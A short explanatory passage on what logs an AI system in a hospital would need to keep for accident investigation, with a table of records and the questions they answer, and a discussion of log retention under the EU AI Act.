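Newer US airliners must record at least 88 kinds of flight data. An AI system in a hospital would need its own recorder. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend recording the evidence used for each action an AI system takes, the system's uncertainty and the rule that permitted the action, though an investigator would need more than this.

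| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model, with its instructions and settings | Did an update cause the error? |
| All the data the system received | Was something missing or wrong? |
| The output and any confidence score, as the user saw them | Could the user have known that something was wrong? |
| Each action by the system and the rule that allowed it | Did the system exceed its authority? |
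| The user's response and the time spent on it | Did anyone really check the output? |
| What later happened to the patient or flight | Was the output wrong, and did it cause harm? |

A language model's explanation can't replace these records, because it may not describe how the model reached its answer. But investigators can rerun a case, changing one detail at a time, to find out what triggered the error.

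They can do this only if the maker has kept the old version. The EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. The missed lung tumour in the liability example was discovered after 14 months, by which time a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the relevant one. For cancer screening, makers and hospitals should keep the model version and the logs for several years.
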